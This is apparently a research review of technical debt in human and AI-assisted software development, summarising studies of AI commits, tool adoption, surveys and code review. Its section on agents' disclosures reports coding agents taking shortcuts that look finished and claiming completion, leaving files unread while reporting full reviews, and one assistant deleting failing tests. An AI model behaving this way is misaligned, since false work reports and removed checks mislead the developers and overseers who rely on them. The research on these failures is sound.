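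Repairing technical debt can also introduce bugs. Yoshimoto and colleagues describe a developer on the Hibernate project who replaced code that a comment had called weird and hacky, but added no new tests and introduced a bug. Across 5,175 removals in eight projects, only 3.4% included new tests for the repaired code. Existing tests often gave some protection, since they ran 60.7% of the flagged code in the latest releases.

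New tests didn't visibly reduce later bugs. Within 30 days, developers had introduced a bug into the same method after 1.72% of technical debt removals with targeted tests and 1.89% of those without. With no time limit, the rates were 6.32% with tests and 4.37% without. However, the group with tests had only 174 removals and 11 bugs, and developers may write tests mainly for the most difficult repairs.

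Debt can survive a strict check, as it did in Commons Lang. The project requires high test coverage and met its target, with tests that exercise 92.9% of the branches in its code (the alternative paths a program can take). Yet the tests ran only 26.9% of the code that developers had flagged as debt. The low figure comes mostly from 18 identical comments in one file, where the tests checked that the code rejected bad input but not what it did with good input.

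### What an admission changes

*SATDBailiff* (AlOmar, Christians and colleagues, 2021) points out that admitted debt can linger and degrade code, but is more visible than debt that nobody documents. In the earlier example of the copied payment code, a comment pointing to the other copy would save the next developer from having to find it, and make it less likely that someone changes only one. The comment doesn't reduce the work of removing the duplication (the principal), but it does reduce the extra work the duplication causes until then (the interest). It also lets the team plan the repair.

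In Austin's game, developers benefit from shortcuts because the shortcuts are secret. A developer who admits one in a code comment gives up some of that secrecy. Open-source developers freely make such admissions, even though the project's history usually shows who wrote each comment. Perhaps they have little to fear from colleagues who take similar shortcuts. The people who would penalise them, such as managers and customers, may also rarely read the code.

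The number of comments admitting technical debt is a poor guide to a project's quality, because a team that starts labelling its shortcuts will appear to have more debt even if its code hasn't changed. Wehaibi and colleagues, whose work Sierra and colleagues summarise, found no clear relation between admitted debt and defects in five systems. Changes involving admitted debt were harder to make, but less likely to introduce new defects. The comments may have made people more careful, or the files without comments may have contained just as much unadmitted debt.

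A comment also reaches only people who open the file. In a survey by Cassee, Di Penta and colleagues (2022), half of the respondents thought it better to discuss such debt in an issue tracker than in the source code. Whoever plans the team's work is more likely to see it there and can set aside time to fix it.

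## What repositories show about code written by AI

Comments in human projects show only the debt that someone chose to mention. Liu and colleagues instead used static analysis to look for debt in AI-written code. They searched public repositories for commits whose records name an AI tool, for example as author or co-author. The October 2026 revision of their study covers 6,299 repositories and 302,579 commits attributed to GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin.

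### What static analysis finds in AI commits

The researchers ran the same checks on each changed file as it stood just before and just after the commit. They counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only in the later version and was on a line that the commit had changed. This gave 484,366 issues:

| Type of issue | Introduced | Share | Most common example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | catching errors too broadly (41,374) |
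| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | using a name that the code never defines (23,856) |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | building file paths in a way that may expose other files (8,677) |

About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue. The share ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, although people may use the tools for different kinds of work. The affected commits introduced an average of 17.5 issues each, so some very large commits may account for most of the issues. The count can also overstate the number of separate mistakes, because one missing definition can trigger a warning everywhere the code uses the name. When the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, about 14% were false alarms.

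The AI commits also removed 439,817 existing code smells, 7,069 more than they introduced. But they introduced more correctness and security issues than they removed, including about 1.5 security issues for each one removed. The counting method favours removals. A new issue counts only if it is on a changed line, while an old issue counts as fixed wherever in the file it disappears, even if the commit just deleted the code around it. The small net reduction in code smells is therefore weak evidence that AI tools leave code cleaner.

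Of the 464,900 issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%). If developers repaired issues at a steady pace, far fewer of the old ones would remain, so most issues seem either to disappear early or to stay. The older issues also came from older models, which makes this comparison less certain. Developers may not have repaired every issue that disappeared, since the study counts an issue as resolved if someone deletes or completely rewrites the file.

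The true survival rate may be higher than 22.7%. The researchers checked by hand whether 99 sampled issues had survived, and their reported accuracy figures are possible only if 48 had. They drew the sample from commits they had already verified, which may have given less weight to huge commits with hundreds of issues. If so, the survival rate for issues in a typical commit may be about twice the overall rate of 22.7%.

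### A swallowed error and a missing name

Two of the study's examples show how different these issues can be. The first comes from ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages. Claude Code changed the part that loads stored information from a file. The new code ignores any error in opening or reading the file and carries on. Whether the file is missing or damaged, the program loads no data and gives no error message, so someone who later wants to know why the data is missing has no way to tell from the program's output. The code would still pass any test that supplies a good file. Developers fixed the problem within hours, in a commit that responded to comments from an automated reviewer.

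Ignoring every failure looks like a typical shortcut, since it needs only two short lines, whereas handling each kind properly takes thought and extra code.

The second example comes from Firecrawl, a tool for extracting text from websites. Devin added a function call that passes a variable named "cache", but the surrounding code never defines it. Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so the program would start normally and then crash when it reached this call. The maintainer fixed the bug after 42 days by removing the undefined variable.

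Devin's version doesn't seem to have saved anything, since the correct code was shorter. Running the function once would have exposed the fault. According to its title, Devin's commit reverted accidental changes to how the program handled "cache", so the fault looks like a slip made during cleanup.

Undefined names make up 82% of the correctness issues, so most of that category resembles the Firecrawl fault more than the ArchiveBox one. Many of the code smells don't look like trade-offs either. They include 28,272 unused variables or parameters and 24,357 unused arguments, and leaving these in saves only the time it would take to remove them. Liu and colleagues count all of these issues as technical debt, but in McConnell's terms most would be unintentional debt.

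Other cases are closer to a real shortcut. In December 2024, a Devin commit added a web request to a search tool without setting a time limit. The request works if the other server answers, but otherwise the program may wait forever. The issue was still in the latest version when the researchers checked.

### Whether people do any better

Liu and colleagues have no human comparison group, so their study can't show that AI tools write worse code than people. They deliberately left one out because they thought an unreliable baseline could bias the results. Developers often use AI without leaving any trace, and a commit labelled as AI-written may include human edits. Code written without AI is also getting harder to find. *When Post-Anchor Metrics Fail* (2026) reports that neutral searches of GitHub in 2026 returned many projects with signs of AI use.

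Among studies that compare agents' code with people's, the closest match is *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which covers files that describe servers and other cloud resources. It paired 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repository and period and checked them for "sustainability smells", most often the lack of a shared record of which resources are running. Agents introduced such a smell in 10.4% of their pull requests and people in 10.3%. Within the margin of error, agents' odds of introducing one could be anywhere from 17% lower to 25% higher than people's. Whether a smell appeared depended mostly on the task and the repository, and most smells arose in pull requests that created new infrastructure.

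The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a laboratory comparison with a different result. Researchers compared Java code from Gemini Pro, ChatGPT, Codex and Falcon with reference solutions written by professionals. Every model's code had more code smells than the reference solutions, and the gap grew with the complexity of the task. But those models are several generations old, and a professional writing a reference solution is probably more careful than one working to a deadline.

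A third result, from bug fixes, favours the agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined bug fixes made by people and identified who had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code's share of those previous commits was 0.33 times its share of all commits in the project. The ratio was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. A ratio of 1 would mean that an agent's commits were as likely as human ones to come just before a fix.

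These ratios are probably too low to be a fair measure of quality. The study counts only fixes made by people, but a developer who writes code with Claude Code may well use it to fix that code too, and those fixes aren't counted. Agents may also work more on new or less important files, where people find fewer bugs. The result is still some evidence against the idea that AI commits are much more likely to introduce bugs.

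Commit size affects all comparisons of this kind. Robbes (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, found that commits made with the help of coding agents are larger than those written only by people. A larger commit has more lines that could contain issues, so an agent could introduce more issues per commit but no more per line.

Counting later repairs also has a measurement problem. *When Post-Anchor Metrics Fail* tested whether a burst of fixes and tests after a major change indicates debt. One simple rule of this kind flagged 243 of 308 such changes in projects with signs of AI use. People then examined 100 of the 308, chosen to cover different patterns of activity, and found only three in which the later work supplied something the original change had lacked. In most of the others, the later work was ordinary maintenance or the original change was not a major one.

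### Projects before and after they adopt an AI tool

Another approach is to follow whole projects over time. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 repositories (807 according to Liu and colleagues, who cite the study) that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file and matched the adopters with 1,380 similar repositories that had no such file.

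The researchers used difference-in-differences. If warnings rose by 40% in the adopting projects and by 10% in similar projects over the same months, they would attribute roughly the difference to adoption. This is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without adoption. Their trends were similar beforehand, which makes this assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same design to agents that submit their own pull requests. It separated 401 projects in which an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that already used an AI code editor. The table shows the estimated average changes after adoption. An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

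| Measure | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

The increase in output with Cursor was brief, which the average doesn't show. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. That gain was gone after two months, but the rise in warnings and complexity lasted.

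A project that adds more code will usually collect more warnings, even if the code is no worse. When He and colleagues modelled each project's month-to-month growth, Cursor no longer had a detectable effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to 9%. They conclude that adopters may have introduced no more quality issues than other projects growing at the same speed. The remaining 9% is their best evidence that Cursor made the code itself harder to follow.

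The same models give a rough estimate of the interest on technical debt, which researchers rarely manage to measure. Their coefficients imply that when complexity doubles, developers add about 39% fewer lines the following month. (The paper reports a 64.5% drop, which is hard to reconcile with its own table.) A 42% rise in complexity would then reduce lines added by about 22%, a substantial drop but too small to explain why the early gain in speed disappeared. He and colleagues suspect that many developers also got frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Lines added is also a crude measure of progress, since a team that spends a month simplifying its code may add very few.

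The projects that already had an AI editor became more complex without getting any faster, so extra output can't easily explain the change. Agents may not explain it either. Complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, and whatever caused that early rise may have continued afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the early differences as a limitation.

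Developers in the comparison projects may already have been using ChatGPT or Copilot, so both studies estimate the effect of adding a tool to existing practice. They also cover tools from 2024 and 2025, and current models may write simpler code.

Neither study measured schedule pressure, which could affect the results. A team that is behind schedule may adopt an AI tool to catch up, and may skip refactoring and tests in the same months. Its code would then get worse after adoption even if the tool wrote code as good as the team's own. Matching projects on past activity doesn't rule this out, because two projects with the same number of commits can have very different deadlines.

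### Debt that developers admit in AI-written code

Some developers write comments about the AI-generated code they have accepted. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched Python and JavaScript repositories for comments written between November 2022 and July 2025 that mention AI-generated code. They found 6,540 different comments, of which 96 also contained a standard marker of debt such as "TODO" or "FIXME". They removed 15 false matches and classified the remaining 81. The last column of the table gives the shares from earlier work by Maldonado and colleagues on admitted debt in general.

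| Type of debt | Comments | Share | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 33 | 41% | 72% |
| Requirement | 17 | 21% | 14% |
| Test | 17 | 21% | 2% |
| Defect | 11 | 14% | not given |
| Documentation | 3 | 4% | not given |

Test debt rose the most relative to its earlier share, from 2% to 21%. In the test-debt comments, developers noted that they still had to check whether the AI's code worked. With only 81 comments in the sample, the shares are imprecise, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise. The search method may explain part of it, because people probably mention that an AI wrote something mainly when they doubt it, which would make doubts more common in the sample than in AI-written code generally.

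The researchers also classified the AI's role in each of the 81 comments. In 34, the developer was unsure whether the AI's code was right or complete. In 22, the developer blamed the AI for a specific problem, such as redundant methods or a crash. In 19, the AI had helped with existing debt, for example by suggesting tests, and in six its role was unclear. So only 56 of the comments express doubt or complaint about AI-written code.

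Developers cited postponed testing, incomplete adaptation to the project and limited understanding as reasons. One developer kept a function that Copilot had suggested but admitted to having "no clue" what part of it did. The debt Cunningham originally described also came from partial understanding, but his team expected to learn more as it worked on the program. A developer who accepts code without understanding it may learn nothing more about it until it breaks.

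Al Mujahid and Imran suggest that some AI-related debt is unintentional and comes from uncertainty about what the code does, whereas ordinary debt, they say, often comes from time pressure or a conscious trade-off. The comments can't establish this contrast. Someone who writes "TODO: test this Copilot generated code" may have skipped the test to meet a deadline. A developer who records a doubt about the code but accepts it anyway has also made a fairly conscious decision, even if the AI tool that wrote it made no comparable choice.

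### Whether agents disclose their own shortcuts

*Characterizing Self-Admitted Technical Debt Generated by AI Coding Agents* (Brahmi, Ouni and colleagues, 2026) analysed 525 comments in which agents admitted technical debt. These were slightly more technically detailed than people's comments, but both kinds often described a problem without saying how to solve it. Agents mostly recorded missing requirements and design problems. Some topics were specific to agents, such as dependencies on other software and the interpretation of a developer's instructions.

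Agents can label technical debt in comments, and their comments are about as useful as people's. The study doesn't estimate what share of their shortcuts agents label, which would require counting the shortcuts they took without a comment. No study described here has that count for both agents and human developers, so it is unknown which group labels a larger share.

An agent can also disclose a shortcut in the message it sends when it finishes. Developers who hand over a long task may read little else. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false claim in this message can lead a developer to accept incomplete work, and can mislead another agent that continues the task.

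Tests of these messages give conflicting results. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) placed agents in small repositories that each contained a proper solution and a shortcut that looked finished. A hidden check showed which one the agent had chosen. In twelve runs, Codex and Gemini CLI each took the shortcut twice and reported the job as done, while most of the fourteen configurations never did.

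*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on long reviews that required reading a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss planted defects.

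The different tasks probably explain much of this conflict. In a small repository with a one-line instruction, doing the job properly takes little extra work. In a long review there is much more to skip, and an agent can write a plausible report without having read everything. The experiments also measured different things, since an agent that leaves out a file without saying so has not necessarily chosen a shortcut that imitates a finished solution. Long reviews seem closer to the conditions in which human developers cut corners, so the less flattering result is probably more relevant here. But neither experiment included people doing the same tasks, and human reviewers may also skip files and approve the work.

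Disclosing a shortcut in a final message also helps less than noting it in a code comment. If an agent tells the developer only in that message that it copied a function to save time, the next person to change the function won't see the warning.

### What a missing label leaves open

When agents leave debt unlabelled, researchers have little evidence that the agents recognised it, which makes the comparison with deliberate human debt much harder to support. For instance, the uncommented ArchiveBox code could come from an agent that was able to handle the errors properly or from one that did not notice a problem.

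Debt that goes unmentioned may still have been noticed, since Austin's developers conceal their shortcuts too. But researchers can ask human developers why they took on a debt, as *Beyond the Code* did, and the developers can answer from memory. An agent asked the same question in a later session doesn't remember the decision. It can only produce a plausible explanation from the code and any saved records, and that explanation may have nothing to do with how the code came about.

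Researchers could narrow this down by giving agents the same tasks with and without an instruction to label every shortcut, then having independent reviewers list the problems in the code. If agents labelled most of the listed problems when instructed to, but few otherwise, that would show they can recognise the debt but don't disclose it unless asked. Such debt would resemble deliberate human debt, and teams could use the labels to plan repairs. If agents missed most of the problems even with the instruction, asking them to be more honest would achieve little.

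The reviewers would also need to count false labels. *When Post-Anchor Metrics Fail* warns that an agent treating ordinary code as debt may make unnecessary repairs and expand a small task far beyond what the developer asked for.

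## What developers say about schedules, sprints and AI tools

Developers most often cite deadlines when researchers ask why they took on technical debt. But people rarely know what they would have written with more time. At the two telecom companies mentioned earlier, researchers had evidence beyond questionnaire answers.

### Twelve patches instead of one fix

Lavallée and Robillard (2015), in *Why Good Developers Write Bad Code*, describe the company where about a dozen teams applied the same quick patch. An observer attended 36 weekly meetings of a team finishing a two-year redesign of a program for managing work orders. The team depended on other software that badly needed a fix, which would have taken about 20 person-days and required a formal, billable change request. The developers instead spent about five person-days writing a wrapper, a layer of code that rearranged the data for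 their own use.

Each team saved 15 person-days by writing a wrapper, but twelve wrappers at five days each took 60 person-days, three times as much as the fix. Once a fifth team wrote a wrapper, the company had used more time than the fix would have taken. The developers said, "Eventually, one team will need to bear the cost of fixing this," but the team that did so would go over budget and face criticism.

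When the researchers presented their findings, the developers agreed that budgets were tight but said deadlines worried them more. An operations manager said budget was rarely an issue, while a marketing manager said it was very hard to argue for more time or money. They may all have been right about their own departments. The researchers had good evidence from watching meetings that teams chose the patch, but the people they asked gave different reasons for that choice.

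Another shortcut at the same company came from a supplier's prices, which a later deadline would not have lowered. The team's program exchanged data with an outside product, and one field accepted only a fixed list of values. The supplier charged for every change to the list, so the team switched the field to free text. This was cheaper at the time, but the program could no longer check the values, and Lavallée and Robillard expected defects that would be hard to diagnose.

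### Time pressure as one cause among several

The other case comes from Lucent Technologies, where 180 people spent 19 months on a release of equipment for optical networks. *Classification and evaluation of defects in a project retrospective* (Leszak, Perry and Stoll, 2002) reports that analysts attributed 40% of the defects to time pressure. They could name several causes for each defect, so time pressure was not necessarily the main one. They named inadequate reviews more often (48%), and individual mistakes (33%) and a lack of knowledge about the system or its field (31%) less often.

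For defects in algorithms, they named time pressure in 70% of cases and inadequate reviews in 75%. They named both less often for missing or wrong functions, with time pressure at 17% and inadequate reviews at 30%. Perhaps hurried teams reviewed each other's work badly, or analysts who thought a piece of work was rushed tended to name both causes.

The judgements were rough. The average defect was about a year old, and an analyst spent 19 minutes on it. Different analysts often reached different conclusions about the same defect, although the team corrected the inconsistencies it found. The only project-level causes listed were time pressure, a management mistake and the effect of another product. On a later release, the engineers classified each defect themselves as soon as they had resolved it, but around 30% of their entries were still inconsistent.

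Algorithm defects, the type most often linked to time pressure, made up only 14% of the defects found after release, while missing or wrong functions made up 68%. But earlier repairs had introduced about 30% of the defects found after release, compared with 5% on average, and Leszak and colleagues suggest that pressure at the end of the project may be the reason. If so, hurried repairs created more work, much as technical debt does.

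### What a sprint rewards

At the start of a sprint, a team chooses the features it expects to demonstrate to a customer or manager at the end. Many teams also give each feature points for its estimated size. The total points they complete in a sprint is called velocity, and they use recent velocity to decide how much to promise next time.

Suppose a team promises five features, and each needs four days of coding, one day of unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and one day of refactoring, or 30 developer-days in total. Someone falls ill, and only 25 are left. The team can finish four features properly and miss one, or skip refactoring and show all five. If only 20 days are left, it can still show all five by skipping the tests as well, but it can't skip the coding because then there would be nothing to show.

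In the demonstration, five features without tests look the same as five with them, and the team's velocity is higher than if it had done the work properly. If the team plans the next sprint from that velocity, it will promise five features again, although it has never had time to do five properly and now has to build on messier code. The team has less incentive to skip tests if a feature earns no points until it has them, but refactoring is harder to protect this way because it's less clear when it is finished.

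This order matches what developers said in interviews for the simulation in *Modeling Dynamics in Agile Software Development* (Cao, Ramesh and Abdel-Hamid, 2010). According to Kuutila and colleagues, the interviewees said that developers under schedule pressure largely ignored refactoring and did less unit testing. The resulting model does not link pressure to development speed, which implies that teams meet their dates by leaving work out.

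The interviewees also thought that pair programming, in which two developers write code together at one computer, might limit corner-cutting because pairs tend to be more disciplined. However, the review describes another study, of 31 developers at four companies, in which people avoided pairing near a release because they believed they would get more done alone. Developers may therefore stop pairing when they are most likely to cut corners.

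Some evidence favours sprints. In the same review, Mann and Maurer report that overtime fell and customer satisfaction rose after the introduction of Scrum, a common method of organising work in sprints. In another study, developers who followed agile practices more closely felt less strain by the end. These findings count against the idea that sprints turn ordinary work into a series of small emergencies. A sprint limits how much a team promises at once and reveals delays within weeks instead of at the end of a long project.

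But overtime measures the strain on people, and it can fall while the code gets worse. The team in the example avoids overtime by skipping refactoring. To find out whether Scrum also reduces debt, researchers would need to measure the code before and after a team adopts Scrum, as well as the hours people work.

### Surveys on the causes of debt

The largest source of developer testimony is InsighTD, a set of surveys that national research teams ran in their own countries. *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (2021) combines 653 responses from six countries. Respondents most often cited time pressure or a deadline as the cause of debt, and delivery delay, low maintainability and rework as its effects. If those answers are right, deadlines lead to debt, which delays later work and makes the next deadline harder to meet.

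The result is more convincing because it comes from several countries, but a cause can be the most cited without a majority of respondents naming it. In the first survey, in Brazil, 107 people named 78 different causes. Respondents also described debt from their own experience, so they had an obvious reason to prefer a cause outside their control.

Rebouças de Almeida, Treude and Kulesza (2021) asked 71 experienced practitioners for examples of how business may contribute to technical debt. The management reasons they cited most often were tight deadlines and putting features before quality. The researchers traced both to business causes, some purely commercial and others arising from a gap between the business and its IT staff. Because the question was about business, practitioners who mainly blamed poor design skills had little opportunity to say so.

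A survey by Nugroho and Chaudron, included in Kuutila and colleagues' review, seems to contradict these findings. They asked developers whether code departs from its design because the design is impractical, because it is incomplete, because it doesn't satisfy the requirements, or because the developers have to meet a deadline. Respondents rated meeting a deadline as the smallest factor, and 27% said a deadline never caused a departure.

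The conflict is smaller than it looks. If everyone answered the question, 73% thought deadlines caused departures from the design at least occasionally. Departing from a design is also different from taking on debt, since a developer may improve the program by ignoring an impractical design, or skip the tests while following the design exactly. The survey does show that fewer people put the deadline first when they can also choose faults in the design. A list of causes that leaves out bad design will probably exaggerate the importance of time pressure.

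The answer also depends on a person's position. In research the review describes on why companies fail to improve their development methods, junior staff named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, but managers gave it less importance. The junior staff may understand the daily work better, or the managers may be reluctant to criticise schedules they set themselves. Surveys of developers alone can't settle which group is right.

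Developers can probably report the effects of technical debt more reliably than its causes, because they experience the effects directly. Terese Besker (2020), in a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, found that developers reported wasting 23% of their working time because of technical debt, which is more than a day in a five-day week. That figure is an estimate, since no one can observe how long the same work would have taken in better code. Besker also found that startups can benefit from taking on debt deliberately, because it lets them release sooner and get earlier feedback. So when a developer says a deadline caused debt, taking on that debt was not necessarily a mistake.

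### Complaints about AI tools

*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh and September interviews with 20 of them. All 137 used AI tools, 93.4% of them several times a day. The survey covered ten kinds of debt, some much broader than design and coding choices. Respondents agreed most often about "people debt" (73.0%), meaning harm to collaboration, learning or skills. Management debt (70.1%), which covers problems in how a team works, and architecture debt (68.6%) followed.

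Most of these statements said only that AI tools "may" cause a problem, so agreement shows concern rather than experience. Other questions asked which problems people had seen, and let them tick several:

| Problem ticked | Share of respondents | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Overly complex code | 68.6% | the AI tool's output |
| Reduced understanding of generated code | 64.2% | how people use the tool |
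| Over-reliance on AI solutions | 58.4% | how people use the tool |
| Inconsistent architecture patterns | 53.3% | the AI tool's output |
| Temporary workarounds | 49.6% | the AI tool's output |
| Unrealistic productivity expectations | 48.9% | the organisation |
| Poorer code review | 47.4% | how people use the tool |
| Duplicated code | 43.1% | the AI tool's output |

The last column is an interpretation, and some rows could fit more than one description. The percentages also don't measure how often each problem occurs, because someone who has seen one temporary workaround counts the same as someone who sees them daily.

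Some developers described the extra work that technical debt causes. One worked on a six-stage approval system built with AI and had to make the same edit in six places whenever a value changed. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees had found it difficult to work out the reasons behind AI-generated code, and seven of them blamed missing comments or documentation.

When asked for a case where AI had reduced debt or improved quality, 46 of 118 respondents mentioned refactoring. When asked for a case where it had caused problems, 33 of 109 mentioned rework. Each question asked for only one kind of example, so comparing the two figures can't show whether the tools do more good than harm.

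*Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 research papers and 73 trade sources, such as company blogs, developer forums and technology news. The table shows how many of them discuss each of several main kinds of debt.

| Kind of debt | Research papers (of 31) | Trade sources (of 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 14 | 56 |
| Design | 2 | 30 |
| Documentation | 0 | 17 |
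| Governance (a lasting need to oversee generated code) | 0 | 19 |
| Fast integration (adding generated code without proper checks) | 0 | 13 |
| Data (flaws passed on from the data behind a model) | 9 | 0 |
| People | 0 | 0 |

People debt tops Jahan and colleagues' list but doesn't appear in Ehsani and colleagues' review, at least partly because their methods differed. Jahan and colleagues asked about it directly, while Ehsani and colleagues reviewed what others had written, using search terms that included most of the traditional kinds of debt but not "people debt". They also put some closely related worries in other categories, such as developers' reluctance to change AI code they don't understand, which they discuss under documentation debt. A ranking of debts therefore reflects the researchers' categories as well as developers' experience.

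The trade sources are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Company blogs make up 38 of the 73, and some of those companies sell code-checking tools, so they may gain from readers' worries about AI-generated debt. Writers can also repeat each other's warnings, so the sources should not be counted as 73 independent observations.

### Whether managers expect too much

Nearly half of the respondents in Jahan and colleagues' survey reported unrealistic productivity expectations as a result of AI-assisted development. This is fairly good evidence that many developers in the sample feel more pressure to work fast. It doesn't show that the pressure produced technical debt, because the survey results don't include whether these respondents also saw more bad code. The survey also didn't compare actual schedules before and after teams adopted AI tools.

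Developers complained about such expectations long before they had coding agents. In an older study covered by Kuutila and colleagues' review, some software engineers admitted that estimating a task had come to mean guessing what the manager and customer wanted to hear. AI tools could make this worse by speeding up only the most visible part of the work.

In the sprint example, each feature took four days of coding, one of tests and one of refactoring. If an agent reduces the coding to one day, the feature still takes three days, plus the time to read code that nobody on the team wrote. A manager who hears that coding is now four times as fast might divide all six days by four and allow a day and a half. That deadline would be unrealistic even though the team had become much faster.

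### Careless agents or hurried people

Developers who complain about AI-related debt often say both that the agent cuts corners and that people in a hurry accept its work without reading it. A developer's account in Ehsani and colleagues' review includes both explanations. A team was racing to add features with an AI assistant during a sprint, and the team's velocity looked excellent. Weeks later, bug reports arrived about unusual cases that the assistant had not handled. The assistant made the mistakes, but a team with more time might have found them before release.

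A few of the accounts Jahan and colleagues collected point more clearly to one explanation. One respondent said an assistant had deleted a set of failing tests, which looks like an agent removing a check it couldn't pass. Another admitted pushing AI-generated code into the project without review because of a deadline. An interviewee had used AI to generate about 65,000 lines of code in five days, and after two weeks of reviewing still hadn't got to every file. To keep up with the AI, the interviewee would have had to read about 13,000 lines a day.

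None of these cases is conclusive. The tests may have been out of date, and the unreviewed code may have been fine. The interviewee with 65,000 lines didn't mention a deadline, so the problem may have been just the volume of code.

Other complaints fit neither explanation well. Every interviewee said that AI had made changes nobody requested. One asked for a simple function and received a whole class with unnecessary file operations. A developer short of time would usually write less. An agent can still make code harder to maintain by adding too much, but that isn't the kind of shortcut a hurried developer takes.

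Missing information is another possible cause. One respondent said that when a prompt gives requirements but no design guidance, the AI finds a "quick temporary solution". Eleven interviewees said that AI sometimes proceeded on assumptions when requirements were unclear. One of them described a rushed project in which developers wrote too little documentation and left design decisions to the AI, which produced needless checks and repeated calls to other services. The deadline had limited the guidance the AI received, so reviewing its code more carefully would have dealt with only part of the problem.

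People's accounts of their own checking are also hard to interpret. In the survey, 89.8% said they always or often verify AI-generated code, yet 47.4% had seen code review get worse, though many may have been thinking of their colleagues when they reported this. Only five people said they rarely or never verify the code before using it, but in answer to another question, 14 said they rarely validate it before production use. At least nine people therefore gave answers that are hard to reconcile, although the two questions differ slightly. Jahan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may blame AI for problems that come partly from unclear requirements, time pressure or their own decisions.

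Both explanations can be true of the same code, because a bad change enters the project only if the agent writes it and a person accepts it. Suppose an agent leaves a shortcut in 20 of every 100 changes. A developer with enough time catches 10 of them, so 10 get through. Under a deadline, the same developer catches only 2, so 18 get through. The agent wrote the same code in both cases, so 8 of the 18 are there because of the deadline, though a developer who finds them later may conclude that the agent is careless.

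## Code review of human and agent changes

Jones suggested code review as a remedy for the shortcuts in Austin's game. A reviewer reads the change while everyone still knows who wrote it. An author who expects this has a reason to do the work properly, so review can prevent shortcuts that the reviewer would not have noticed. Review also spreads knowledge. Someone who reviews the copied payment code learns that two copies exist, and may be able to tell the author about a function that would have made the second copy unnecessary.

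A coding agent might get only some of these benefits. A reviewer can find a fault in an agent's code much as in a person's, but the agent may not retain the correction, and it may write the same code whether or not anyone will read it.

### Review in human teams

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that in most surveys, developers mainly want review to improve code by making it easier to read and maintain. It is harder to show that review does this. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, cite repository studies that link participation in review to later quality, but teams that review carefully may also test carefully or just have more time. The analysts at Lucent Technologies often blamed defects on inadequate reviews, but once someone has found a defect, it is easy to say that a better review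 would have caught it.

Review takes time before a deadline, but it may save more time later. Kuutila and colleagues cite Ebert and Jones, who noted that projects that are better at removing defects tend to have shorter schedules. Delays typically happen during testing, and a program that enters testing with too many defects can't leave until enough of them are fixed. This is only a correlation, and an easy project would have both few defects and a short schedule.

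Teams under pressure often don't make this investment. In a survey of 226 people from companies of different sizes and countries, also covered in Kuutila and colleagues' review, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to software review, more than named any other obstacle. The survey didn't measure how many reviews they skipped or what those reviews would have found. Verner and colleagues studied eight projects and traced six failures to teams leaving out quality checks because of overly aggressive delivery dates.

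According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers who are short of time inspect changes hastily, approve them with little more than "looks good to me", or leave them unreviewed. The first two are shortcuts of the kind Austin described. An approval after a glance looks the same as one after an hour's reading, and whoever works with the code later has to deal with any problems the reviewer missed.

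A team can't fix this quickly by hiring. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites a finding that people can take up to a year to become effective reviewers in a new workplace. The paper also gives some typical review speeds from before agents became common. The median time from submission to acceptance was under 24 hours in eight large open-source projects and under four hours at Google, where the median developer did four reviews a week.

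### How people handle agents' pull requests

Studies disagree on how often people review agents' work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that Duma and colleagues found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues looked only at merged pull requests and found that the share without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to close to the rate for human pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. The 61.4% figure may therefore reflect an early period when people merged agents' code unchecked.

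However, the reviewer was often the person who had asked for the code. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the change, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues regard both choices as defensible. For technical debt, it seems better to count the developer as the author, because a developer facing a deadline has much the same reason to accept an agent's shortcut as to take one.

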